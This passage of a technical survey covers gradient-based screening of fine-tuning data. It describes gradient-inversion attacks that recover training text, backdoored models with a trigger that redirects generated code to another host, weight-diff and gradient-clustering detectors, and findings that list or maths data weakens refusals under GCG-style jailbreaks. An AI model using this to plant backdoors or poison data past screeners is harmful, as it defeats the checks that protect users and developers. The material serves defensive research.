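The early attacks on federated learning worked by trial and error. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) started from random token vectors and adjusted them until they produced nearly the same gradient as the real text. Because "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can give similar gradients, the attack also repeatedly rearranged the words and used GPT-2 to favour orders that looked like natural language. It recovered parts of short sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply when the gradient came from several sentences at once.

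*DAGER* replaced the guessing with the span test, which checks whether a candidate hidden state is a linear combination of the gradient's columns. If the number of tokens in an example is smaller than the layer's width, a hidden state that wasn't in the example will almost certainly fail the test.

In the earlier example with the hidden states $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the combinations of the gradient's columns form a plane, and the vector $(1,0,0)$ is 0.89 away from it. A randomly chosen vector has essentially no chance of lying exactly on the plane. With a third independent token, the combinations fill the whole space, so every candidate passes and the test is useless.

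The error vectors must also be linearly independent, or two tokens can merge into one piece. In practice, the check needs a tolerance because rounding moves even a true hidden state slightly off the plane.

Testing every possible text this way would take forever, so the attack goes one token at a time. What enters the first layer depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. The attacker can therefore test the entire vocabulary and keep the tokens that pass. That gives a bag of words. To put them in order, the attacker turns to the second layer, where the hidden state at each position also depends on everything before it. Starting from a correct opening, the attacker tries each word in the bag as the next token, keeps the one that passes, and moves on. This works because models such as GPT-2 and Llama only look backwards. BERT, which also looks ahead, offers no such foothold.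 With eight film-review sentences at once, the attack scored about 37 on BERT, compared with 100 on GPT-2. (These are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, with 100 for a complete match.)

The relevant case for screening is a single example, where the attack rarely fails. It perfectly recovered a 512-token passage of legal text from a GPT-2 gradient, while *LAMP* scored 10 on the same passage. *DAGER* also reports scores above 99 for a single text in Llama-3 70B. When the loss covers every next token, the attack misses only the last token, which is used only as a target. Even after ten passes over 16 sentences in small batches, the attack still recovered 95% of the text from the overall weight change.

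### Mixed and noisy gradients

The span test fails when a gradient mixes too many tokens or contains too much noise. Two methods from 2026 each address one of these problems.

Li and Li looked at larger batches. Their method, SOMP, uses the span as a rough filter to collect plausible tokens, then assembles them into candidate sentences with a search guided by a language model. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. In their tests with parts of the method removed, this last step mattered most.

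On 16 long film reviews mixed into one GPT-J-6B gradient, SOMP scored 76 on ROUGE-L, which also rewards correct word order, while the older span test scored 32. Sixteen reviews of up to 512 tokens each can exceed the model's width of 4,096, so exact recovery is not expected. On short sentences the gap was only about five points, and the span test still did very well with a single review. The difficulty comes from mixing long examples together, so a screener who computes one gradient per example avoids it. SOMP recovered some readable text even with 128 reviews. Unlike the span test, it has no guarantee, and because a language model helps choose the words, a fluent reconstruction may still be wrong.

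A pass-or-fail test is brittle because a little noise pushes true hidden states outside the tolerance. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead minimizes the distance between the hidden states and the spans of the gradients. The attacker starts with a random vector for the next token, runs it through the first 15 layers, and keeps adjusting it to bring the resulting hidden states as close as possible to the spans in all those layers. Because the layers are used together, no single one has to be conclusive. When the adjustments are finished, the attacker looks up the nearest real token.

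On Gemma-3-4B with a 16-token text and no noise in the gradient, the span test scored 94 and the new attack 99. With noise of size 0.00001 added to each entry of the gradient, the span test fell to zero and the new attack scored 97. At 0.001 the new attack still scored 71, and models fine-tuned with this much noise learned about as well as models fine-tuned without any. Mixing texts lowered the score here too, to 19 with eight texts and the same noise.

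Storing the gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, also reduced the span test's score to zero, while the new attack lost about five points. This seems at odds with *DAGER*, which reports near-perfect recovery from Llama models at 16-bit precision. The two set-ups use different models and tolerances, and the span test evidently depends a lot on such choices. The new attack is more robust but needs more computation, with 500 random starts for every token and up to 3,000 adjustments for each. Kalikman and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how long each text is, and they expect the attack to weaken as the number of tokens approaches the model's width.

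A developer who gives per-example gradients to an outside screening service has therefore more or less given it the data. But the attacks need whole gradient matrices. They would not work on a list of singular values, for instance, because it contains no directions and so has no span to test.

### Reading a finished weight change

One can also read the total change to the weights after training, rather than one example's gradient before it. Bulut (November 2026) did this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that he fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase in the prompt makes the generated code contact `billing.northwind.invalid` instead of the requested `billing.northwind.test`.

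A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and writes one page of words. Some rows come from projecting the main singular directions of the weight changes onto the vocabulary. A singular direction has no sign, so these rows show that training changed how the model writes a word, but not whether the word became more likely. The more informative rows come from the last MLP. The script feeds it the vector for a single token, once with the old weights and once with the new ones, and projects the difference between the two outputs onto the vocabulary. This difference is the same shift as before, summed over a whole training run. For a backdoored model, one row typically shows that the new weights promote "invalid" when the input token is "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models showed this.

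A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). Detection fell with the share of poisoned examples, from 15 of 16 models when they made up 22% of the data to 11 of 16 at 4%. The verdicts depended on both the evidence and the stated purpose. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47, and when the description permitted the redirect, it flagged only one.

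The method works in a much narrower range of cases than these figures suggest. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models with a backdoor that adds an extra web request, and none of the 12 with a backdoor that changes one character of the host name. It caught 2 of 16 models with harmful rules that another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP stayed the same and half of the page was empty. Bulut could not show that the reviewer beats a simple script that looks for a new word at a host name. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. The same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters when given a comparison of the old and new models' predictions on six ordinary tasks.

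As a control, Bulut trained clean models on data containing just as many `.invalid` addresses, but only where the task asked for one. The word appeared on 2 of 736 pages. The original model could already copy such an address from the task, and did so in 300 of 300 trials, so it had little to learn. The pages reflected changes in behaviour much more than words that were merely present in the data. The same should be true of a single example's error vectors, which are small wherever the model already predicts the text.

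This reading comes too late and is too coarse for a data screener. It covers the accumulated effect of between 900 and 5,400 examples over two passes, so it can show that something went wrong but not which rows caused it. It also can't show the trigger, because it contains no information about when the model promotes a word. The imprint side might show the trigger. Bulut mentions concurrent work by Khilar, who found a token of the trigger phrase in changes to the early matrices that read each token.

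### What a screener can do with the words

Exact recovery shows that the gradient of a single example usually contains the example's text, including the word order. If a screening score misses a harmful row, the information was probably in the full gradient and was lost during compression or scoring. The recovered text is of no use to a screener, who already has the original.

The recovered text also doesn't show the direction of the change. Reversing the sign of every error vector reverses the gradient, so a training step would push the model away from the response it was meant to learn. The columns still span the same space, so the span test returns the same text. Vocabulary projection does show the difference, because "Paris" moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

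But whether a direction toward certain words is harmful depends on context. The Alpaca row that lists "Mercury, Venus, and Earth" would presumably produce the names of planets, which wouldn't explain why training on such rows weakens a model's refusals. A row with insecure code would produce pieces of code. Bulut's reviewer could reach a verdict because it had a description of the intended change to compare with the words, and clean models that showed what ordinary training does. A data screener would need something similar, such as readings from rows already known to be safe.

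None of these studies used word readings to filter a training set. Katz and colleagues explained and edited models, the recovery papers demonstrated privacy attacks, and Bulut reviewed models that had finished training. To test whether the readings help with screening, someone would have to remove rows based on them, train a model on the rest, and check whether it is safer than one trained on data screened with an ordinary text filter.

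## Finding groups of examples that push a model the same way

A screener who reads one gradient as words must still decide whether those words are a bad sign. With thousands of gradients, the screener can instead look for directions that many of them share, then read the examples behind each direction. This method doesn't require naming a harm in advance, whereas screening with a target set mostly finds harms that resemble the ones already in the set. A batch of poisoned rows might show up as one of the shared directions.

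### Clustering whole gradients

The simplest approach puts each example into one group. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, did this with 10,000 single-token predictions from a language model with 19 million weights. They measured the angle between each pair of gradients and used a clustering algorithm to divide the predictions into 400 groups. Most groups contained predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. Some were more abstract, such as a group of different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

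Gradient groups can differ a lot from groups based on meaning. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences and found that similarity in meaning hardly predicted how similar their LoRA gradients were in Llama 2 7B. They also clustered 12,000 examples by gradient, drawn equally from finance, children's stories, code and mathematics. One group mixed code with financial calculations, with typical words such as "function", "return" and "price", while another was about finance, with words such as "stock", "tax" and "loan". When they trained a separate adapter on each gradient group, Llama 2 7B scored 59.1% on the mixed test, compared with 53.3% for groups based on text embeddings.

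Putting each example into a single group makes screening harder because one example can teach a model several things. A recipe for a poison, written as a numbered list, teaches the model about both lists and poisons. If it is grouped with other lists, the screener may miss the content about poisons.

### Splitting gradients into shared parts

Sparse dictionary learning allows an example to belong to several groups. It looks for a fixed set of directions, called atoms, such that every gradient is approximately a sum of a few of them. The gradients need a correction before this works well.

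Almost every gradient has large components along certain directions in weight space, whatever the example is about, and these can hide the differences between gradients. For example, the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second components have opposite signs. If 10 is a typical size for the first component and 1 for the second, dividing by these sizes gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the similarity drops to zero.

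The general version uses the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Common estimates build it from the average squared gradient, so a direction that is large in most examples also has high curvature. If $Q$ contains the matrix's independent directions and $\Lambda$ their curvatures, the corrected gradient of example $i$ is

$$\tilde g_i = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,Q^\top g_i$$

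The formula expresses the gradient in these directions, then divides each entry by the square root of its curvature. In practice, people add a small constant to the curvatures to avoid dividing by nearly zero. For an adapter with 2.2 million weights, the full curvature matrix would have almost five trillion entries. A standard approximation called EKFAC avoids forming this matrix by building $Q$ separately for each weight matrix, from the main directions of its hidden states and the main directions of its error vectors.

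Dictionary learning then chooses the atoms $d_k$, each of length 1, and the amounts $a_{ik}$ in which the examples use them, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \tfrac12 \Big\lVert \tilde g_i - \sum_k a_{ik}\, d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_k |a_{ik}| \right)$$

The first term measures the part of each gradient that the atoms don't reproduce. The second penalizes the use of atoms, with weight $\alpha$, which keeps the number per example small. If the atoms are perpendicular, the best amount of each atom is its overlap with the gradient, moved toward zero by $\alpha$ and stopping at zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, overlaps of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the example uses only the first two atoms.

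Any set of gradients produces atoms, including random ones, so a screener needs some way to tell which atoms stand for a real group. One measure is coherence, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the examples that use the atom most. If $T_k$ is that set of examples,

$$\text{coherence}(k) = \underset{i \neq j \,\in\, T_k}{\text{average}}\; \cos(\tilde g_i, \tilde g_j)$$

An atom can also be turned back into a weight change, by applying the correction a second time:

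$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, Q\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\, d_k$$

To first order, this update changes the loss on example $i$ by $g_i \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\tilde g_i \cdot d_k$. The loss therefore falls most on examples whose corrected gradients point along the atom, much as it would after a training step on the whole group. Reversing the sign of the update pushes the model away from what it would learn from the group.

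### What 500 atoms contained

An experiment in March 2026 applied this method to Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, using 5,000 instruction examples and a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices. It produced 500 atoms at $\alpha = 0.1$. Computing the gradients took under three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, and the remaining steps took about 25 minutes on CPUs. Only 5 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The descriptions below are based on reading the 20 examples that used each atom most.

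| Rank by coherence | What the top examples have in common | Coherence | Examples using the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivia with a one-word or numeric answer | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 5 | Sorting items into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |
| 16 | Writing code in various languages | 0.201 | 25 |
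| 25 | Step-by-step instructions | 0.152 | 50 |
| 38 | Refusing when the input is unclear | 0.111 | 47 |
| 41 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |
| 43 | Database queries and other technical expressions | 0.102 | 9 |

These are types of task or forms of answer. None of the 50 most coherent atoms is about a subject such as medicine or history, though one for science and maths facts comes closest. Trivia questions about rivers and about film stars seem to teach the model much the same thing, which is to answer in one word.

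Some atoms had strong effects when applied as weight changes. The bulleted-list atom raised the share of answers written as bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. Another atom reduced systematic refusals of unclear or incomplete requests from 50% to zero, but this doesn't show that an atom can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

Coherence did not predict how strongly an atom steered the model. The bulleted-list atom ranked 41st by coherence, so a screener who read the top 20 would have missed it. An atom with low coherence can still steer strongly because the weight change uses only the atom, while coherence also depends on the rest of each gradient. If each gradient in a group has length 1 and overlap $c$ with the atom, and the rest of each gradient is unrelated to the rest of the others, then the cosine similarity between any two is $c^2$. A coherence of 0.103 corresponds to an overlap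 of about 0.32, so the atom accounts for roughly a tenth of each gradient's squared length. The other nine tenths lower the coherence but do not affect steering.

### Would a harmful group stand out?

The experiment included no poisoned data, so the following points about screening are inferences. Since the atoms mostly reflect task types, a harmful subject in an ordinary format may not have its own atom. Instructions for making a weapon could fall in the same step-by-step atom as recipes and bicycle repairs. Subtly wrong medical advice would probably look like any other explanatory answer. Subject groups are still possible, since Sridharan and colleagues found one for finance, but finance made up a quarter of their data.

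A small group may also fail to get its own atom if a larger group would lower the objective more. Giving a new atom to $m$ examples that each have an overlap $c$ with it lowers the objective above by about $m(c-\alpha)^2/2$, if no other atom covers the same direction. Twenty-five poisoned examples with an overlap of 0.5 would lower it by 2.0. A group the size of the bulleted-list one, with 143 examples and an overlap of 0.32, would lower it by about 3.5, even though its members are much less alike.

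The method might still find a group of 25 examples in 5,000. Only nine examples used the atom for database queries, and between 20 and 60 used each of several code atoms. Code differs sharply from ordinary prose, which probably helps. Poisoned rows that all end with the same malicious link might be distinctive enough too. But the number of groups is limited, and their sizes fall off quickly. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between rank and size on logarithmic axes, so a group ten times further down the ranking is about 17 times smaller. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more.

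Some defences flag examples whose gradients are isolated. EPIC, which *SAGE* (2026) uses for comparison, clusters examples by gradient during training and drops the isolated ones. This could catch a lone poisoned row that has no atom of its own, but it would also drop unusual but harmless rows, and it could miss a poisoned batch large enough to form a cluster. *ProtegoFed* (2026) is built for backdoors and instead assumes that the poisoned rows will cluster separately from the main body of data.

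A group defined by format may itself be a safety problem. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) clustered training examples by their internal representations, picked a cluster of list-format questions, and fine-tuned a model on 100 of them, which weakened its safety guardrails. The paper's explanation is that a model overfits when the examples are too similar. The finding fits the planets example from Alpaca, and it means a screener shouldn't dismiss an atom just because its examples look like harmless lists. Deleting every list, though, would also remove useful data.

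A screener could find out which atoms matter by applying each one as a weight change and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers. This would take 500 safety tests, or 1,000 if the screener tries both signs, but it wouldn't require fine-tuning the model or guessing what the harm looks like. The results would apply mainly to the start of training. *ClusterUCB* (2025) found that gradient clusters made at the start became less accurate on most benchmarks as the weights changed, although they still captured most of the influential examples late in training.

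### Learning one chosen feature

*GRADIEND* starts with a feature that the user picks and learns a single direction for it. Drechsel and Herbold (2025) mainly used gender, with sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could". They computed one gradient with "she" as the correct word, $\nabla_+$, and another with "he", $\nabla_-$, and subtracted the second from the first to get $\nabla_\pm$.

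At the output layer, the error is $p - e_{\text{she}}$ when the target is "she" and $p - e_{\text{he}}$ when it is "he". Subtracting the second from the first gives $e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}}$. The model's probabilities $p$ cancel, so backpropagation carries only the contrast between the two words to earlier layers.

A very small network then learns to predict this difference from the first gradient, with a single number $h$ in between:

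$$h = \tanh(w_e \cdot \nabla_+ + b_e) \qquad\qquad \nabla_\pm \approx h\,w_d + b_d$$

The first formula compresses a gradient with millions of entries into a score between −1 and 1. The second expands the score into a weight change, which can make the model more or less biased. Across seven models, the score had an average correlation of 0.98 with gender. The average fell to 0.88 when the test included neutral words, which should score zero. In the Llama models, correlations for race and religion were as low as 0.71, probably because Llama splits many of the relevant words into several tokens.

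Confident predictions are hard to group by gradient because their gradients are close to zero. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), which applies GRADIEND to German articles such as *der* and *die*, solves this by using the gradient for the alternative word as input instead. That gradient is large when the model is confident in the original word.

The obvious feature for screening would be compliance versus refusal, but the experiments cover features such as pronouns, religion and sentiment. The user also has to supply both sides of the contrast, which loses the main advantage of unsupervised grouping. The learned feature may also be narrower than its name suggests. In *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), a sentiment feature clearly separated the positive and negative words used in training but did less well on new ones. A harm feature could similarly do less well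 on harms phrased in unfamiliar ways.

Gradients may not be the best signal for recognising a chosen feature. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six methods on 15 tasks and ten models. Averages of the models' internal activations were best at detecting whether a feature was present, while gradients were best at changing the models' behaviour. Both results are relevant to screening, but the comparison tested only detection and direct changes to the model. It did not test how well each method predicts the effect of training on a text.

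### Groups that did reveal a harmful behaviour

Subtracting one answer from another also helps with unsupervised grouping. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this method, with activations instead of gradients, to look for harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. The data came from preference training, where each row has one prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. For each row, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one. They also ran ordinary user prompts through the model as it was before and after this training stage, and took the difference between the two answers' average activations. They then compared every prompt with every row and clustered the results.

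Some clusters were about formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. The training rows that matched the first of these had accepted responses that complied and rejected responses that refused, so they trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The rows that matched the second trained it to refuse. The two responses in each row answer the same prompt, so the subtraction removes much of the subject and task type and makes the difference between complying and refusing easier to see.

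This worked on real data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. But Goodfire's researchers already knew that the model complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, and Goodfire does not claim that the clusters alone would have identified this problem. The method also needs the finished model, which a screener doesn't yet have. Ordinary fine-tuning rows have only one response, so to use the same subtraction before training, a screener would have to generate a second one, for example by having the original model answer the prompt.

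## Scoring examples by their similarity to known harm

A screener who already has examples of the harm can use them as a target set instead of searching for unknown groups. The screener computes the gradients of these examples and estimates how much training on each row of the dataset would lower the model's loss on them. A lower loss on a harmful answer means the model is more likely to give it. The full estimate takes a great deal of computation for large models, so practical methods simplify it. They also have to account for rows whose gradients resemble those of the target set for the wrong reason, such as a shared topic or fluent English.

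### From the influence function to a dot product

The estimate comes from statistics, where it is known as an influence function. Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Imagine a model whose weights already minimise the average loss over its training data, and give one example a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient $g_{\text{train}}$ now pushes the weights away from the minimum. The rest of the data pushes back, and pushes harder in directions where the average loss bends sharply. If $H$ is the curvature matrix, the two forces balance once the weights have moved by

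$$\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\,H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

Multiplying this movement by the target's gradient gives the change in the target's loss. Without the factor $-\varepsilon$, the result is the influence score:

$$g_{\text{target}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{train}}$$

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight makes the target answer more likely. The dot product of two corrected gradients from the previous section gives the same score, because each contains half the correction.

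Even with the EKFAC approximation, this score is slow to compute for large models. Coalson, Bae and colleagues report in *IF-GUIDE* that scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one H100 processor.

Leaving out $H$ gives the plain dot product $g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}$. He and colleagues derive it by showing that one training step on the training example, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the model's loss on the target by about $\eta$ times this dot product. TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) adds up such products over several checkpoints from a training run. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) uses the same idea to choose data for instruction tuning, but first scales each gradient to length 1, so the dot product becomes the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. He and colleagues also scaled their gradients, because the raw dot product favoured short responses.

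Each simplification can change which example comes out on top. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 9 for the first and 1 for the second, and the target's gradient is $(3, 1)$:

| Training example | Gradient | Influence score | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 1.33 | **12** | 0.95 |
| B | (1, 2) | **2.33** | 5 | 0.71 |
| C | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | **1** |

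Example A has a large gradient on the first weight, but changing that weight increases the loss on the other training data. Training on that data counteracts the change, so A has less lasting effect than B. The dot product doesn't account for this because it estimates the effect of a single step, before further training on the other data. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the gradient. It ranks C first because C's gradient points in exactly the target's direction, although training on C would hardly change the model.

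The evidence favors cosine similarity over the influence score, although this reasoning suggests that the influence score should work best and cosine similarity worst. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chats and compared scores by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would get less than 0.01. With gradients from Llama-3.2-1B, the dot product reached 0.55, EKFAC 0.61, cosine similarity 0.69 and LESS 0.70. The other small model gave a similar order, with EKFAC only slightly above the dot product and slightly below cosine similarity. Gradient length apparently varies for reasons that have little to do with harm, and removing that variation helped more than adding curvature. None of the scores combined curvature with cosine similarity, so the test doesn't show that curvature is useless.

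### Harmful answers minus refusals

He and colleagues were the first to use these scores to find harmless-looking data that damages safety. Their target set was tiny: ten questions about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer. They added a second set with the same ten questions and a refusal or other safe response to each, averaged the gradients within each set, and scored every row $z$ by

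$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}} \;-\; g(z)\cdot \bar g_{\text{safe}}$$

The score is high when training on $z$ would make the harmful answers more likely and the refusals less likely. The subtraction should cancel much of what two answers to the same question have in common, as in Goodfire's comparison of accepted and rejected responses.

He et al. computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response. They found these more informative than the whole response, probably because a model's opening words usually show whether it will help or refuse.

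Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on only the 100 highest-scoring rows of Alpaca raised its attack success rate, as judged by GPT-3.5, to 66.5%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random rows and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. The figure of over 70% in the paper's abstract comes from a different method, which compared the hidden states of the last token instead of gradients and reached 71%. On Dolly, another instruction dataset, rows selected by gradients produced a rate of 53.3%, compared with 31.8% for rows selected by hidden states and 8.2% for random rows.

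Without the refusals, the gradient score failed. The attack success rates after training on the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring rows were:

| Dataset and score | Highest 100 | Lowest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful answers minus refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% |

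When the target set contained only harmful answers, the rows furthest from it did more damage than the closest ones, and on Dolly the ranking was nearly reversed. He et al. suspect confounding factors that similarity to the harmful answers doesn't capture, but don't identify them.

The selected rows were mostly lists and maths. When the target questions were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca rows asked for a list. When they were about hate speech, 32 were maths or unit conversions. Then He and colleagues tested whether these formats alone had an effect. Training on 100 lists found by keyword gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 maths questions gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the responses in 100 random rows as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. Training on the rewritten rows raised the rate from 13% to 55.5%.

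The rewriting experiment is good evidence that format itself can cause the harm, since the questions stayed the same. He et al. conjecture that lists shift the first words of a response away from "I'm sorry" and toward "1. The first step is". A keyword search for maths questions came fairly close to the gradient score, so a simple text rule could have found many of these rows. But someone would have had to know which keywords to search for, and the gradients helped identify them.

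The experiment is also a limited test of screening. It trained on only the 100 worst rows, whereas a screener removes such rows from a much larger dataset, hoping that the rest does less harm. Training on all of Alpaca gave a rate of 34.6%, and the paper doesn't report the rate without the 100 worst rows.

### Neutral words and misleading refusals

A harmful text consists mostly of harmless words. A bomb recipe contains articles, verbs and units of measurement, and each word contributes to the gradient. Suppose a target text has 50 tokens, of which 5 contribute $(1,0)$ each, the harmful direction, and 45 contribute $(0,1)$ each, the direction of ordinary English. Its gradient is $(5, 45)$. A harmless training text with 50 ordinary tokens has the gradient $(0, 50)$, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.994. A second harmful text just like the target would score 1, only 0.006 higher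 than the harmless text. If the gradients contained only the harmful direction, the harmful text would score 1 and the harmless text 0.

Coalson and colleagues ran into this problem with influence scores that included curvature. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and scored each training document against a set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to a tenth of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The high-scoring documents often contained common tokens such as punctuation and "the".

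Like He and colleagues, they solved this by subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic completions. They also scored each training token separately, then trained the model to make the worst 2% of tokens less likely instead of deleting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected toxicity of the most toxic of 25 completions fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Removing text with an ordinary toxicity filter lowered it only to 0.339. But training against a token is a stronger measure than deleting it, so the better token scores may explain only part of this gap.

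Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, proposed attribution as an alternative to moderation classifiers, which are costly to train and limited to predefined kinds of harm. A later paper from the same project, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones that only make it fluent. Its method, DRA, tries to remove the noise that neutral tokens add to both the target texts and the training texts before comparing them, and it can use hidden states as well as gradients. In finding jailbreak data and detecting gender bias, DRA clearly improved on existing similarity scores and outperformed the best competing detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers.

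Refusals in the training data cause a related problem. When a user asks for a bomb recipe and the assistant declines, the row has nearly the same prompt as an unsafe row, and its response often shares some of the same vocabulary. Jiao and colleagues repeated their test with such rows among the harmless data. For Llama-3.2-1B, scores fell from 0.69 to 0.51 for cosine similarity, from 0.70 to 0.48 for LESS, and from 0.55 to 0.30 for the dot product. All three methods ranked many refusals as unsafe. The best guard classifiers, which are language models trained to label unsafe text, lost only 0.01 or 0.02. Deleting the examples ranked most similar to known harm may therefore remove examples that teach the model to be safe.

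### Making gradients small enough for a million examples

He and colleagues worked with datasets of tens of thousands of rows at most. Reddy and colleagues wanted to filter the nearly one million examples of Tulu 3, and for this they developed SimpleLoRIF, a shortened version of an earlier method called LoRIF. The method never builds a full gradient matrix. It starts from the hidden states $x_i$ and error vectors $\delta_i$ that each token contributes, and multiplies them by fixed random matrices that shorten each one to 32 numbers. Adding up the outer products of the short vectors gives

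$$M = \sum_i \big(P_{\text{out}}^\top \delta_i\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^\top x_i\big)^\top$$

This is a 32 by 32 table with 1,024 entries, whatever the size of the original matrix. Like the random matrix in LoRA, the projection preserves inner products on average.

Next, the method approximates each table by a single outer product, $M \approx u v^\top$, and stores only $u$ and $v$. That takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024 and discards everything in the table outside its strongest direction. The similarity of two examples is then a sum over the layers $\ell$:

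$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)\,(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

It has the same form as the inner product of two single-token gradients, because each stored gradient again has rank one. If the method covers all seven weight matrices in each of four transformer blocks, it stores about 1,800 numbers per example, or 1.7 billion for all of Tulu 3. Storing the full tables would take 27 billion.

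LoRIF includes curvature, but Reddy and colleagues dropped it. They argue that they need only a ranking, not an accurate estimate of how much each example changes the loss. That reason isn't sufficient, because the example with two weights shows that curvature can change the ranking as well as the size of the scores. Jiao and colleagues' finding that curvature added little supports the choice better.

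The biggest saving came from shortening the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four blocks of the model, so the backward pass can stop there. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks based on a maths task, in which they used gradients to predict which test questions a model would newly get right after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight hardly improved on four. They did not check whether four is also best for safety. With this setting, processing the whole dataset took about an hour.

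The unsafe responses in the target set came from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers. They cover many kinds of harm, and a single average could hide the differences between them. He and colleagues similarly suggested that ten examples from one category give a cleaner average than a diverse mixture. SimpleLoRIF divides the targets into clusters and scores each training example against the nearest cluster. Unlike the score of He and colleagues, its score covers the full response and does not subtract refusals.

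### Training on the filtered data

Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 with the highest scores and called the rest SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on it, three times each with different random seeds, and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. For comparison, they also removed 20% at random, by the score of He and colleagues, and by the verdicts of a language-model judge. The judge was Qwen 3 8B, which read each example and rated how unsafe it was from 0 to 5. The attack success rates were:

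| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by the judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by harmful answers minus refusals | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every model. The paper's reported reduction of up to 22% is relative. The rate fell from 47.7% to 37%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points. The relative reductions for the small Llama and Olmo models are 20% and 14%. All the models except the 8B one still complied with a substantial share of attacks. The 8B model was much harder to attack to begin with, and SafeTulu cut its rate by 4.7 points, compared with 2 points for random removal.

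The gain also appeared under ActorBreaker, an attack that leads the model toward a harmful answer over several innocent-looking questions. SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate by 6.7 points in Qwen and by 3 to 4 points in the other models. The models rejected harmless requests about as often as before, so they did not become safer by refusing everything. Their scores on maths, code and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. On some of these tests, the small models scored not far above guessing, so a loss would have been hard to detect. The 8B model scored well enough for a loss to show, and there was hardly any.

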